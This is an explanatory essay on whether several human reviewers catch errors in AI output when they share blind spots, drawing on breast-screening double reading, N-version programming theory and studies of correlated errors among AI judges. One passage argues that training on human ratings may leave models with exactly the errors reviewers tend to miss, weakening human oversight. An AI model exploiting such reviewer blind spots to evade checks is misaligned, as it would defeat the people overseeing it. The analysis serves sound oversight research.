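# Does having several people review AI output catch its errors when the reviewers share blind spots?

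## What is redundant review, and why look to breast screening for evidence?

Redundant review means having two or more people check the same item for the same kinds of error. Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) often rely on redundant review as a safeguard. One person reads the AI's output before anyone acts on it, and when that person misses something, the organisation adds a second reviewer. The second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. If all the reviewers are likely to miss the same class of errors, they have a shared blind spot, and adding more reviewers of the same kind mostly adds cost.

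Two American law firms have had to describe such a miss to a judge. In *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, Dukanovic (2025) explained how a false citation got past the firm Latham & Watkins. Dukanovic had asked Claude, an AI model, to format a citation to a real article, and Claude gave the wrong title and authors. The colleagues who checked the citation opened the link, confirmed that the article supported the testimony and corrected the volume and page numbers, but did not notice that the title and authors were wrong. The firm then introduced "multiple levels of additional review".

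In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) wrote to a New York bankruptcy court about a filing that contained AI-invented citations. The firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policy, and its general process for reviewing citations also missed the errors, which opposing lawyers found. The list of corrections had around three dozen entries, according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026).

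At Latham & Watkins, a second reviewer with the same routine (open the link, confirm the substance, fix the page numbers) might well have missed the title too. Two anecdotes are too few to show how often that happens, but it can be measured in breast cancer screening, where many programmes have used two reviewers for decades and kept records of what each one decided.

### One examination, from first reader to clinic

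Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years in England and every two years in Norway. In double reading, two trained readers each judge every mammogram.

In England, two readers examine each woman's breast screening images. The first, who may be a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, records in a national database whether to return her to routine screening or recall her for further tests. The second then reads the same images. In blinded reading, the second reader does not know what the first decided. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software hides the first opinion by showing the word "Entered" in its place. In that paper's data on 1.1 million women, the second reader worked blinded for only 34%. In north-east Scotland, second readers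 start blinded but may choose to see the first opinion, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023).

If both readers see nothing suspicious, the woman gets a normal result and the reading ends. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. At 13 of the English centres a single third reader made the final decision, and at 33 a group did. If both readers want a recall, the woman usually goes to an assessment clinic for more imaging and sometimes a biopsy. Some centres arbitrate these cases too, to limit the number of recalls.

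Other programmes arrange the steps differently:

- In Norway, each reader scores each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, report that any score of 2 or more from either reader sends the case to a consensus discussion, with a third radiologist if the two cannot agree.
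- In the Dutch screening that Duijm and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, followed, the two radiologists also discussed their disagreements, but the woman went for further tests if even one of them still thought it necessary.
- Two British services in a study that Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, summarise had different rules. One arbitrated only disagreements, the other any case that either reader wanted to recall.
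- In the United States one reader is the norm. For Canada, the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* treats a second reading of only those cases already under consideration for recall as the most realistic option.

The Canadian option would reduce false alarms, but it could not catch a missed cancer, because the second reader would never see the examinations that the first reader passed. Arbitration has a similar limit. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) points out that an arbitrator can increase only the specificity of the reading, not its sensitivity. Arbitrators see only the examinations that a reader has flagged, so they cannot catch a cancer that both readers passed.

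### The basic measures, for 1,000 women

In England, screening finds cancer in about 9 of every 1,000 women, and about 3 more are diagnosed before their next screen, according to the national programme's guidance, *Breast screening* (2024). In Cooper and colleagues' data, about 4% of women, or 40 in every 1,000, were recalled.

| | Cancer found at or after this screen, before the next | No cancer found | Total |
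|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 9 | 31 | 40 |
| Not recalled | 3 | 957 | 960 |
| Total | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |

The recall rate is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer who were recalled, is 9 out of 12, or 75%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were not recalled, is 957 out of 988, or about 97%. Even with specificity that high, most of the recalled women do not have cancer, because so few women have it.

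The 3 cancers in the second row are interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. Another group, next-round cancers, is found at that next screen. Martiniussen and colleagues found about 5 of these per 1,000 women who came back after two years.

Many of these tumours were not visible at the time of the screen, so they were not misses. Some were too small to show, and some had probably not formed. According to the English guidance, about 80% of interval cancers left nothing visible on the earlier mammogram, 13% showed changes so subtle that most readers would not have detected them, and 7% were cancers that most readers would have caught. Of the 30 interval cancers among 10,000 women, 24 left no visible sign, 4 left a very faint one and 2 were plain misses.

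Measured sensitivity therefore depends heavily on what counts as a miss, even when the readers' work is the same. If only the interval cancers with some visible sign count, the 75% in the example rises to about 94%. If all interval cancers count, along with 5 next-round cancers (a figure taken from Norway), it falls to about 53%. Length of follow-up matters for the same reason. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled three studies of double reading that had followed women for one, two and three years respectively, and the guideline group lowered its rating of the evidence partly because of this difference.

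The cancers that left a visible sign matter most for studying blind spots, since no reader can flag what the image does not show. Their count is also the least certain, because it depends on people re-examining old images. In England, at least two reviewers examine these images independently, without seeing the images taken at diagnosis, and only afterwards check whether anything they noticed matches the site of the tumour. They put a case in the worst category only if all of them agree that they would have recalled the woman. These are sensible precautions against hindsight, but they don't help with a sign that readers in general do not recognise. The reviewers have the same training as the original readers, so they will record such a cancer as "not visible".

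### Counting what both readers missed

Most workplaces would struggle to produce even this imperfect count, usually because of verification bias. People check only the flagged items, so errors that everyone missed never enter the figures. In the table above, a programme with no follow-up would know of only the 9 cancers it caught, so its sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

The effect is worse when comparing two reviewers. In the Norwegian data, screening found 3,024 cancers among 487,118 women. Both radiologists had flagged 2,327 of them, and only one had flagged the other 697, or 23%. These numbers alone are enough to work out how often one reader caught a cancer the other missed. But the number of cancers missed by both would be zero for any pair of readers, good or bad, because a cancer enters the data only if at least one reader flags it.

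During follow-up, the Cancer Registry of Norway recorded 911 interval cancers among the same women. In 735 of them (81%), both radiologists had scored the examination as normal. In most of the other cases, at least one radiologist had flagged the examination, but the consensus discussion had dismissed it. Not all 735 were errors. Martiniussen and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which 20–25% of interval cancers were visible on the previous mammogram. If that share applied to the 735, both readers would have overlooked something visible in roughly 150 to 180 cases. The true number is probably lower, because the cancers that a reader did flag were presumably easier to see.

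Counts like these need a very large number of examinations. De Vries and colleagues had 83,265 from Scotland, split among 81 pairs of readers. At 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, each pair would have about three, so the researchers left interval cancers out and counted only cancers found after a recall. They saw no link between how often a pair agreed and how many cancers it found. This is weak reassurance, because joint misses could show up only as a slightly lower detection rate, and the pairs' rates ranged from 0 to 31 per 1,000, with the widest scatter among pairs that had read few examinations together.

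Cooper and colleagues' English dataset is much larger, with more than 400 readers at 43 centres. It records each reader's decision separately, showing what each one flagged before arbitration. Some verification bias remains, because when the researchers estimated accuracy, they counted women with no recorded interval cancer as true negatives, even if those women had no follow-up data.

So screening offers large numbers of cases, separate decisions and a later check on the cases that everyone passed. Overall, double reading finds an estimated 0.4 to 1 extra cancer per 1,000 women, according to the European Commission's evidence.

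### How far the comparison with AI review goes

Reviewing AI output corresponds fairly well to breast screening. The AI-written brief or block of code is like the mammogram, and an error in it is like a cancer. A reviewer flagging a passage is like a reader recalling a woman, and looking up the cited case is like the assessment at the clinic. An error that surfaces after release is like an interval cancer.

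Sullivan & Cromwell's invented citations came to light that way. The firm then re-read its other filings in the case and found more mistakes that nobody had counted before. They were mostly clerical, and the firm did not attribute them to AI. If the opposing lawyers had been less careful, the firm's records would presumably have shown no errors in the filing. Few organisations have anything like a cancer registry that they could use to find errors nobody complained about.

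But a screening reader makes one decision about each examination, whether to recall the patient, while a reviewer of text has many things to check. A single footnote has a title, authors, a page number and a claim that the source must support, and the Latham & Watkins team checked some of these carefully but missed others. If two reviewers of a long document look for different kinds of error, they may not be doing redundant review.

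Reviewers of AI output also judge a different kind of thing. In ordinary double reading, people judge an X-ray image, which comes with no opinion about whether cancer is present. AI output is usually a finished answer, so the reviewer is judging somebody else's opinion, or something very like one. Much of the research on AI in screening does not test how people judge such an answer. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) covers thirteen publications in which AI served as a second reader, sorted examinations by risk or marked up images for people to judge. Several were simulations on past cases, where no reader had to respond to the AI at the time.

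A few recent studies bear most directly on AI oversight. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, had people arbitrate between a human reader and an AI system. As Xi and Golden describe it, 22 readers worked in pairs through 8,732 cases from the two services, and in the AI arm they saw the first reader's opinion next to the AI's, with the suspicious regions highlighted. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the AI read first, and the human second reader knew whether the first opinion came from a machine or a colleague. The GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), had people review AI output in live screening. An AI system flagged 1,345 extra cases for human review, the reviewers recalled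 55 of the women, and 11 had cancer. These studies are few and recent, while the evidence on two people reading an image goes back decades.

The last difference is that a tumour's appearance on an X-ray does not depend on what radiologists noticed in the past. Developers, however, commonly train language models on people's ratings of their output, and raters can mark down only the errors they notice. This training could remove the obvious mistakes and leave the ones people tend to overlook. If it does, human reviewers of AI text will share more blind spots than two radiologists do, and those blind spots may shift with each new model.

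## How much can a second reviewer add when errors are correlated?

If two reviewers each miss 22% of the errors in a document and their misses are independent, fewer than 5% of the errors will get past both. Independence means that the second reviewer is no more likely than usual to miss an error that the first one missed. Usually, though, the second reviewer is more likely to miss it. In the example worked out below, 16% of errors get past both reviewers.

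The mathematics comes from software engineering. For critical systems such as flight control, some manufacturers have separate teams write versions of the same program, then run the versions together and choose each output by vote. This technique, N-version programming, works only if the versions fail on different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what happens when some inputs are harder to handle than others.

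### Why reviewers who never communicate miss the same errors

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the central point with two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, equally common condition, each lands tails 60% of the time. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. They actually do so in 26%, the average of 0.4² and 0.6². Although the coins don't influence each other, tails on one is a sign that the 60% condition holds, which makes tails on the other more likely.

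Some errors are harder to spot than others, so an error that one reviewer has missed is probably a hard one. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied this reasoning to checking a single program for faults, which is similar to having several people review the same AI output.

They start from a difficulty function, θ. For each possible error, θ is the probability that a reviewer of a given kind misses it. A "kind" here is a pool of people with similar training and methods, such as the radiologists in one screening programme. If nine in ten of them would miss a particular error, its θ is 0.9. The argument has four steps:

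1. A reviewer picked at random from the pool misses error *i* with probability θ(i).
2. Two reviewers from the pool, working without contact, both miss error *i* with probability θ(i)². For this one error, the first reviewer's result gives no information about the second's. This is conditional independence.
3. Across all errors, weighted by how common each one is, a single reviewer misses the average of θ, written E[θ].
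4. Across all errors, two reviewers both miss the average of θ², written E[θ²].

The average of a squared quantity always equals the square of its average plus its variance, so:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Simple multiplication gives the term (E[θ])², which would be the whole answer under unconditional independence, meaning that the reviewers' misses are independent for an error picked at random, whose difficulty nobody knows. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from error to error. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all errors are equally hard to spot. Two reviewers of the same kind can therefore do at best as well as independent reviewers, and only if all errors are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

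Keeping reviewers apart does not make their errors independent. The derivation already assumes perfect separation, and the variance remains. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that early advocates of N-version programming tended to assume that teams who did not communicate would produce programs that failed independently.

### A worked example

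To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that 80% of errors are easy and 20% are hard, and that a reviewer misses 5% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer misses | 5% | 90% | 22% |
| Two of the same kind both miss | 0.25% | 81% | 16.4% |
| Three of the same kind all miss | 0.01% | 72.9% | 14.6% |
| Two would both miss, if independent | | | 4.8% |

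The variance of θ is 0.1156. Adding it to 0.22², or 0.0484, gives the 16.4%.

Out of 100 errors, the first reviewer misses 22, of which 4 are easy and 18 hard. The second reviewer also misses 16.4 of those 22, so the conditional miss rate (the miss rate among errors that the first reviewer missed) is 75%. The second reviewer would catch 78% of all errors when working alone, but catches only 25% of those the first reviewer missed, because the first reviewer has already caught most of the easy ones. A third reviewer catches fewer than 2 more.

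An organisation cannot predict how many errors a pair of reviewers will miss from their individual miss rates alone. Suppose two reviewers each miss 22% of errors. Together they would miss 4.8% if all errors were equally hard to catch, and 22% if they always missed the same ones.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson reported the first strong test of the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Earlier experiments had assumed independence or had other aims.

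Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with a reference program's.

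Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, and on two of the tests eight programs failed together.

Many of the failures came from similar mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. In the researchers' preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. The students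 also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. According to a 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, groups of three programs voting by majority in the experiment were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the groups would have been several hundred times as reliable.

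In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They tried 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Most of the faults were in two of the 15 launch conditions, where many of the programs computed the wrong kind of circle. Majority voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one bad program caused more than half of all the failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. Voting could not help where two of the three programs shared a mistake, and some groups still failed 419 times.

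### Three sources of correlation

Two reviewers can miss the same error because it is hard for anyone to see, like a tumour that leaves only a faint mark on a mammogram. They can also miss it because they have the same training or habits. For example, someone with a different checklist could easily have caught the wrong title that the Latham & Watkins lawyers overlooked. Reviewers can also influence each other. A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has passed an item may look at it less carefully.

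Shared difficulty and shared habits both enter the formula through θ. Since θ describes only one kind of reviewer, it does not distinguish an error that nobody can see from one that only this kind overlooks. Seeing a colleague's or a machine's answer breaks the conditional independence assumed in the derivation, so the result can be worse than the formula predicts. Blinded reading removes this influence but does not reduce shared difficulty or shared habits.

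Knight and Leveson largely ruled out contact between their programmers. They also recruited at two universities, which should have reduced the effect of shared training, yet the common faults appeared at both. The geometry may have been hard for everyone, or students may learn similar habits everywhere. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

Researchers can run a cleaner test with AI models, which can judge the same items without seeing each other's answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. By majority vote, the nine models were right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Difficulty,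 measured by how much the people disagreed, explained only 7% of this gap, or 13.5% with a finer grouping of the items. Most of the correlation therefore had little to do with what people find hard. Shared training is a plausible cause, but the study did not test it directly.

Models from the same developer tend to share more errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where 21 configurations of AI judges assessed data about products sold online, the average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. (0 means no correlation, and 1 means two judges make errors on exactly the same items.) Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found something similar when twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent errors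 would have given, but less than 30% when all five programs came from the same model.

Adding an AI reviewer from another developer may still help little. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to pick the better of two responses. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Between a leading model and a smaller one that anyone can download, the correlation was only 0.07. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause. Human review probably has a similar problem, because a second reviewer from another department or firm may still miss the same errors as the first.

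### Reviewers of a different kind

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written by different methods. For two kinds of reviewer, A and B, each with its own difficulty function, the share of errors that both miss is:

E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the errors that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. A variance can't be negative, but a covariance can, so a mixed pair can catch more errors than it would if the two reviewers' misses were independent.

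Suppose reviewer B misses 25% of the easy errors in the worked example but only 10% of the hard ones. B then misses 22% of all errors, the same share as A. But of the 22 errors in 100 that A misses, B also misses, on average, only 1 of the 4 easy ones and 1.8 of the 18 hard ones. A and B together therefore miss 2.8% of all errors, compared with 16.4% for two reviewers like A.

Littlewood and colleagues used data from an experiment in which computer science students looked for faults in simulated railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven had learned to read the code and 36 to test how it ran. The researchers planted eight faults in each of two programs and recorded what share of each group missed each fault. These shares are direct estimates of θ.

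In the second program, some faults were hard for one group and easy for the other. One fault escaped 15% of the code readers but 94% of the testers, while another escaped 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers. The predicted results for pairs differed accordingly:

| Share of faults missed in the second program | Predicted by the model | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 25.3% | 19.4% |
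| Two testers | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| One reader and one tester | 17.9% | 21.7% |

In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, so the mixed pair would miss slightly more faults than if the two reviewers' misses were independent. It would still miss only 19.9% of the faults, compared with 23.5% for two code readers. A different kind of reviewer can help even if both kinds find many of the same errors hard to catch.

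The numbers of students and faults were small, and nobody worked in pairs. The researchers calculated the joint results from individual ones, so the results leave out any influence one reviewer might have on the other. Still, this evidence is closer to redundant review than any evidence on separately written programs. For those programs, Littlewood and colleagues suspected in 2001 that negative covariance might be "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity".

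A second reviewer's accuracy matters as well as its difference from the first. Littlewood and Miller's guarantee that a mixed pair beats two reviewers of the same kind holds only if two of kind A would do as well as two of kind B. If B is much worse than A, two reviewers of kind A may be the better choice. Hossain and colleagues found an example of this trade-off among AI judges. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones greatly reduced the average error correlation, but the mixed panel of eleven was right on 91.5% of items, while three of the leading models on their own were right on 93.3%.

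### How the AI system changes the result

The averages in the formulas depend on how common each error is, which in turn depends on the AI system. A new model can therefore change how well a pair of reviewers performs even if the reviewers stay the same.

Suppose that 60% of the model's errors are hard, instead of 20%:

| Share of errors missed | 20% hard | 60% hard |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer of kind A | 22% | 56% |
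| Two of kind A | 16.4% | 48.7% |
| One of kind A and one of kind B | 2.8% | 5.9% |
| Two of kind B | 5.2% | 3.1% |

With the harder errors, a second reviewer of kind A adds even less, missing 87% of what the first one missed. The mixed pair is best when most errors are easy, but two reviewers of kind B are best when most are hard. An organisation that chose its reviewers to suit last year's model might now have the wrong pair.

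The share of errors that are hard can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model makes 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones in a given amount of work, and its successor makes 13 easy errors and the same 20 hard ones. The total falls by two thirds, and about 60% of the remaining errors are hard. Two reviewers of kind A would have let 16.4 errors through before and now let through 16.2, so the people who rely on the output get almost none of the improvement. Meanwhile, the number of errors the reviewers catch falls from about 84 to 17, so anyone who tracks only caught errors will think the output has become much safer than it has.

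Automated checks before human review could have a similar effect. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and testing may remove mostly the faults unique to one program, leaving those caused by misconceptions that programmers share. Their 27 programs had all passed such tests, and about half of the remaining faults involved two or more programs.

The weights can reflect harm instead of frequency. Littlewood and colleagues repeated their derivation with each fault weighted by how often it would make the program fail, and got formulas of the same form. Weighting by harm may change which pair of reviewers is best, since reviewers who catch the most errors do not always catch the most damaging ones.

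### Adding reviewers without end

The limit on what more reviewers can achieve depends on how the process combines their decisions. If a flag from any one reviewer is enough, adding reviewers will eventually catch every error that has some chance of detection, but this can take a great many reviewers. In the original example, five reviewers of kind A still miss 11.8% of errors, ten miss 7.0% and twenty miss 2.4%. If their misses were independent, five would miss only 0.05%. If no reviewer of kind A could see the hard errors at all, the miss rate would never fall below 20%, however many of them reviewed the output.

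Extra reviewers also raise false alarms. If twenty people each wrongly flagged 3% of sound items, and their false alarms were independent, together they would flag 46% of sound items. Few organisations could follow up so many flags, so larger groups often need a stricter rule, such as a majority vote.

With majority voting, the limit is much harsher. Eckhardt and Lee showed that as the number of voters grows, the failure rate approaches the share of cases in which θ is above one half, plus half the share in which it is exactly one half. If most reviewers would miss an error, adding reviewers only makes it more certain that the majority will miss it. In the example, three reviewers of kind A voting by majority miss 20.0% of errors, barely fewer than one reviewer alone, and adding more leaves the figure at about 20%. Adding voters can even increase failures, as in one of Eckhardt and Lee's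 hypothetical cases, where the failure rate was lowest with seven programs and rose with more.

Another way to express the limit is to ask how many independent votes a group is worth. For *k* reviewers with an average error correlation φ, the usual estimate is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

As *k* grows, this approaches 1/φ. In Kohli's study the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. The first five alone were worth 1.96. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. In the worked example the correlation is 0.67, so the ceiling for reviewers of kind A is about 1.5 votes.

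Hossain and colleagues point out that the number of effective votes summarises lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be, so it does not directly show how many errors will get through. It also leaves out which errors the reviewers share, and that determines whether a different kind of reviewer would help.

Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. That is roughly twice the figure for the nine models, but probably too favourable to the humans. The study treated the answer most annotators chose as correct, so a mistake that most of them made was not counted as an error.

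## How many more errors does a second human reader catch?

In breast screening, a second reader typically raises the number of cancers found by 7% to 13%. If readers missed cancers independently, the gain would be two to five times as large.

### One reader compared with two

Duijm and colleagues, in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, followed 106,093 examinations at two Dutch screening units between 2003 and 2006. Eight radiologists read them in changing pairs. Screening and two years of follow-up found 770 cancers. The first readers had flagged 492 of these, a sensitivity of 63.9%. Second reading and discussion of disagreements raised the total to 528, or 68.6%, and the number of women recalled from 1,315 to 1,448. The second readers added 148 recalls and 37 cancers, while the discussions dropped 15 of the first readers' recalls, including one for a woman who had cancer.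 The second readers had access to the first opinion but tried to decide before looking at it.

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) studied 99,013 later examinations in the same part of the country. Here the second reader did not know the first reader's decision, and either reader could have a woman recalled. First readers found 616 cancers and second readers found another 82, which raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 women. False positives rose from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000. Second readers added about 6.5 false positives for each extra cancer they found, compared with 3.8 for each cancer found by first readers.

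Arbitration can prevent those extra recalls. Yee's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* describes an English study of 805,206 women by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, in which second readers found 627 of the 7,055 cancers that screening detected. First readers alone would have recalled 4.76% of the women, and recalling everyone either reader flagged would have raised the rate to 6.19%. After arbitration it was 4.08%, so the programme found more cancers and recalled fewer women than single reading would have.

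Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, found the same pattern when they pooled earlier research, including 17 studies that compared double with single reading. Where the programme used arbitration, double reading raised the odds of detecting a cancer by somewhere between 2% and 15% and lowered the odds of recall by 4% to 8%, although the effect on recall varied widely between studies. The computer aids of that period did worse than a second human reader, raising recalls without a clear gain in detection.

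The Dutch and English studies took their figures for "one reader" from first readers who knew that a colleague would also look. Coolen and colleagues, like the English researchers, warn that someone reading alone might behave differently. If lone readers are more careful, the gain from a second reader is smaller than these studies suggest.

### The gap between real and independent readers

In Duijm's data, the first readers missed 36.1% of the cancers. If the second readers had been equally accurate and their misses had been independent of the first readers', both would have missed about 13% of the cancers, and sensitivity would have been 87% instead of 68.6%. The second readers caught only 37 of the 278 cancers that the first readers had missed, or 13%, although a typical reader caught 64% of all cancers. When two readers are equally accurate, the correlation between their errors is one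 minus the ratio of these two rates, which here is 1 − 0.13/0.64, or about 0.8.

Three other datasets allow a similar calculation. The first, from von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues' *Screening mammography* (2018), contains both readers' separate decisions for 54,808 women in and around Copenhagen, 578 of whom had cancer. The second is Cooper and colleagues' English dataset, which includes interval cancers for three years.

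The third dataset is from Stockholm. *Range of Radiologist Performance in a Population-based Screening Cohort* (Salim, Dembrower and colleagues, 2020) covered 110 radiologists and 418,041 women. It found a first-reader sensitivity of 73% but did not report a figure for two readers. A smaller study by the same group, which did report one, covered 25 radiologists and 8,805 women, about 740 of whom had cancer (Salim, 2023, *Deep learning algorithms for tumor detection in screening mammography*). In that study, first readers caught 77.4% of the cancers, second readers 80.1%, and double reading with consensus 85%, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists, AI make a great team in screening mammo*.

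| | First reader's sensitivity | Two readers, observed | Two readers, if independent | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2003–2006, partly blinded | 63.9% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 0.80 |
| Netherlands, 2013–2015, blinded | 71.1% | 80.6% | 91.7% | 0.54 |
| Denmark, 2012–2013 | 65.6% | 72.0% | 86.8% | 0.64 |
| Stockholm, 25 radiologists | 77.4% | 85% | 95.5% | 0.63 |
| England, 2012–2014, blinded | 74.4% | 81.4% | 94.4% | 0.72 |
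| England, 2012–2014, not blinded | 73.9% | 81.4% | 94.5% | 0.73 |

The Dutch rows are based on the assumption that second readers were as accurate as first readers, and in the English rows only cancers found at screening count as caught. Follow-up also differed between programmes, so small differences between rows mean little. But in every programme, the two readers' errors were far from independent.

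### How much of the correlation comes from the readers?

These correlations overstate how alike the readers are. Any two readers would have "missed" the many cancers that left no visible sign, which raises the correlation even if the readers have nothing in common. Consensus discussions raise it further, because a cancer that one reader flagged but that was dismissed in discussion looks like a joint miss in the final result.

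The Danish data show how large these effects can be. After consensus, 162 cancers remained undetected. One reader or the other had flagged 18 of them, and both had missed the other 144. Using the readers' own decisions instead of the consensus result lowers the correlation from 0.64 to about 0.51.

Some of the 144 may not have been visible to any reader. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, cites studies in which 17% to 58% of interval cancers were visible in hindsight on the earlier mammogram. If the same range applies to the 144, the correlation for visible cancers was only about 0.1 to 0.4. The true correlation may be higher, because reviewers looking back can share the original readers' blind spots.

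Duijm's data allow a better check, because radiographers, who take the X-rays, also read every examination. They flagged 64 of the 242 cancers that the two radiologists had missed, so at least those 64 were visible. Even if the other 178 left no sign, the correlation between the radiologists would still be above 0.5. Some of that correlation probably arose because the second radiologist could see the first one's opinion.

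An organisation deciding whether to pay for a second reviewer of the same kind needs the raw figure, because some errors in AI output also can't be detected by reading, such as a plausible number with no source to check it against. The corrected figure is a better guide to how many errors a different reviewer might still find in the same material.

### Radiographers as additional readers

In Duijm's study, two radiographers read each mammogram together immediately after taking it. The radiologists did not know the radiographers' opinion when they made their own first decisions. This let the researchers work out what different teams would have found:

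| Readers | Cancers found, of 770 | Sensitivity | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 492 | 63.9% | 1,315 |
| Two radiologists | 528 | 68.6% | 1,448 |
| One radiologist and two radiographers, recalling every flagged case | 579 | 75.2% | 2,076 |
| Two radiologists, who then reviewed the radiographers' flags | 564 | 73.2% | 1,570 |
| Two radiologists and two radiographers, recalling every flagged case | 592 | 76.9% | 2,161 |

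The radiographers caught 87 of the 278 cancers that the first radiologist missed, more than twice as many as the second radiologist did. This looks like the benefit that the covariance formula predicts from a different kind of reader, but the readers differed in other ways too. There were two radiographers and only one second radiologist, and the radiographers were properly blinded. Adding the radiographers also produced 761 more recalls, compared with 148 for the second radiologist. About one in nine of the radiographers' extra recalls found a cancer, compared with one in four of the second radiologist's.

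Recalling every case the two radiologists flagged would have raised their sensitivity only from 68.6% to 68.8%, so that rule does not explain the difference by itself. The radiographers' readiness to flag cases may explain more. Among the eight radiologists, those who recalled more women also tended to catch more of the cancers, so a second radiologist with a lower threshold might have narrowed the gap. The difference in detection between the two teams, 5.46 against 4.98 cancers per 1,000 women, was also small enough to be due to chance.

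In the actual programme, radiologists reviewed the 713 examinations that only the radiographers had flagged. They recalled 122 of these women and found 36 cancers. Of the 591 women they did not recall, 28 turned out to have cancer. Compared with recalling everyone the radiographers flagged, the review therefore found more than half of the extra cancers with about a sixth of the extra recalls.

Radiographers also helped in a British trial of lung cancer screening. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* (Nair, Screaton and colleagues, 2017), a radiographer first marked possible nodules (small spots that may be early cancers) on a CT scan. A radiologist then accepted, corrected or rejected each mark and searched for any nodules the radiographer had missed. Four radiologists read 369 scans in all, some this way and others alone. With a radiographer's marks, their average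 sensitivity rose from 77.5% to 90.8% and reading time fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes, but false positives rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan.

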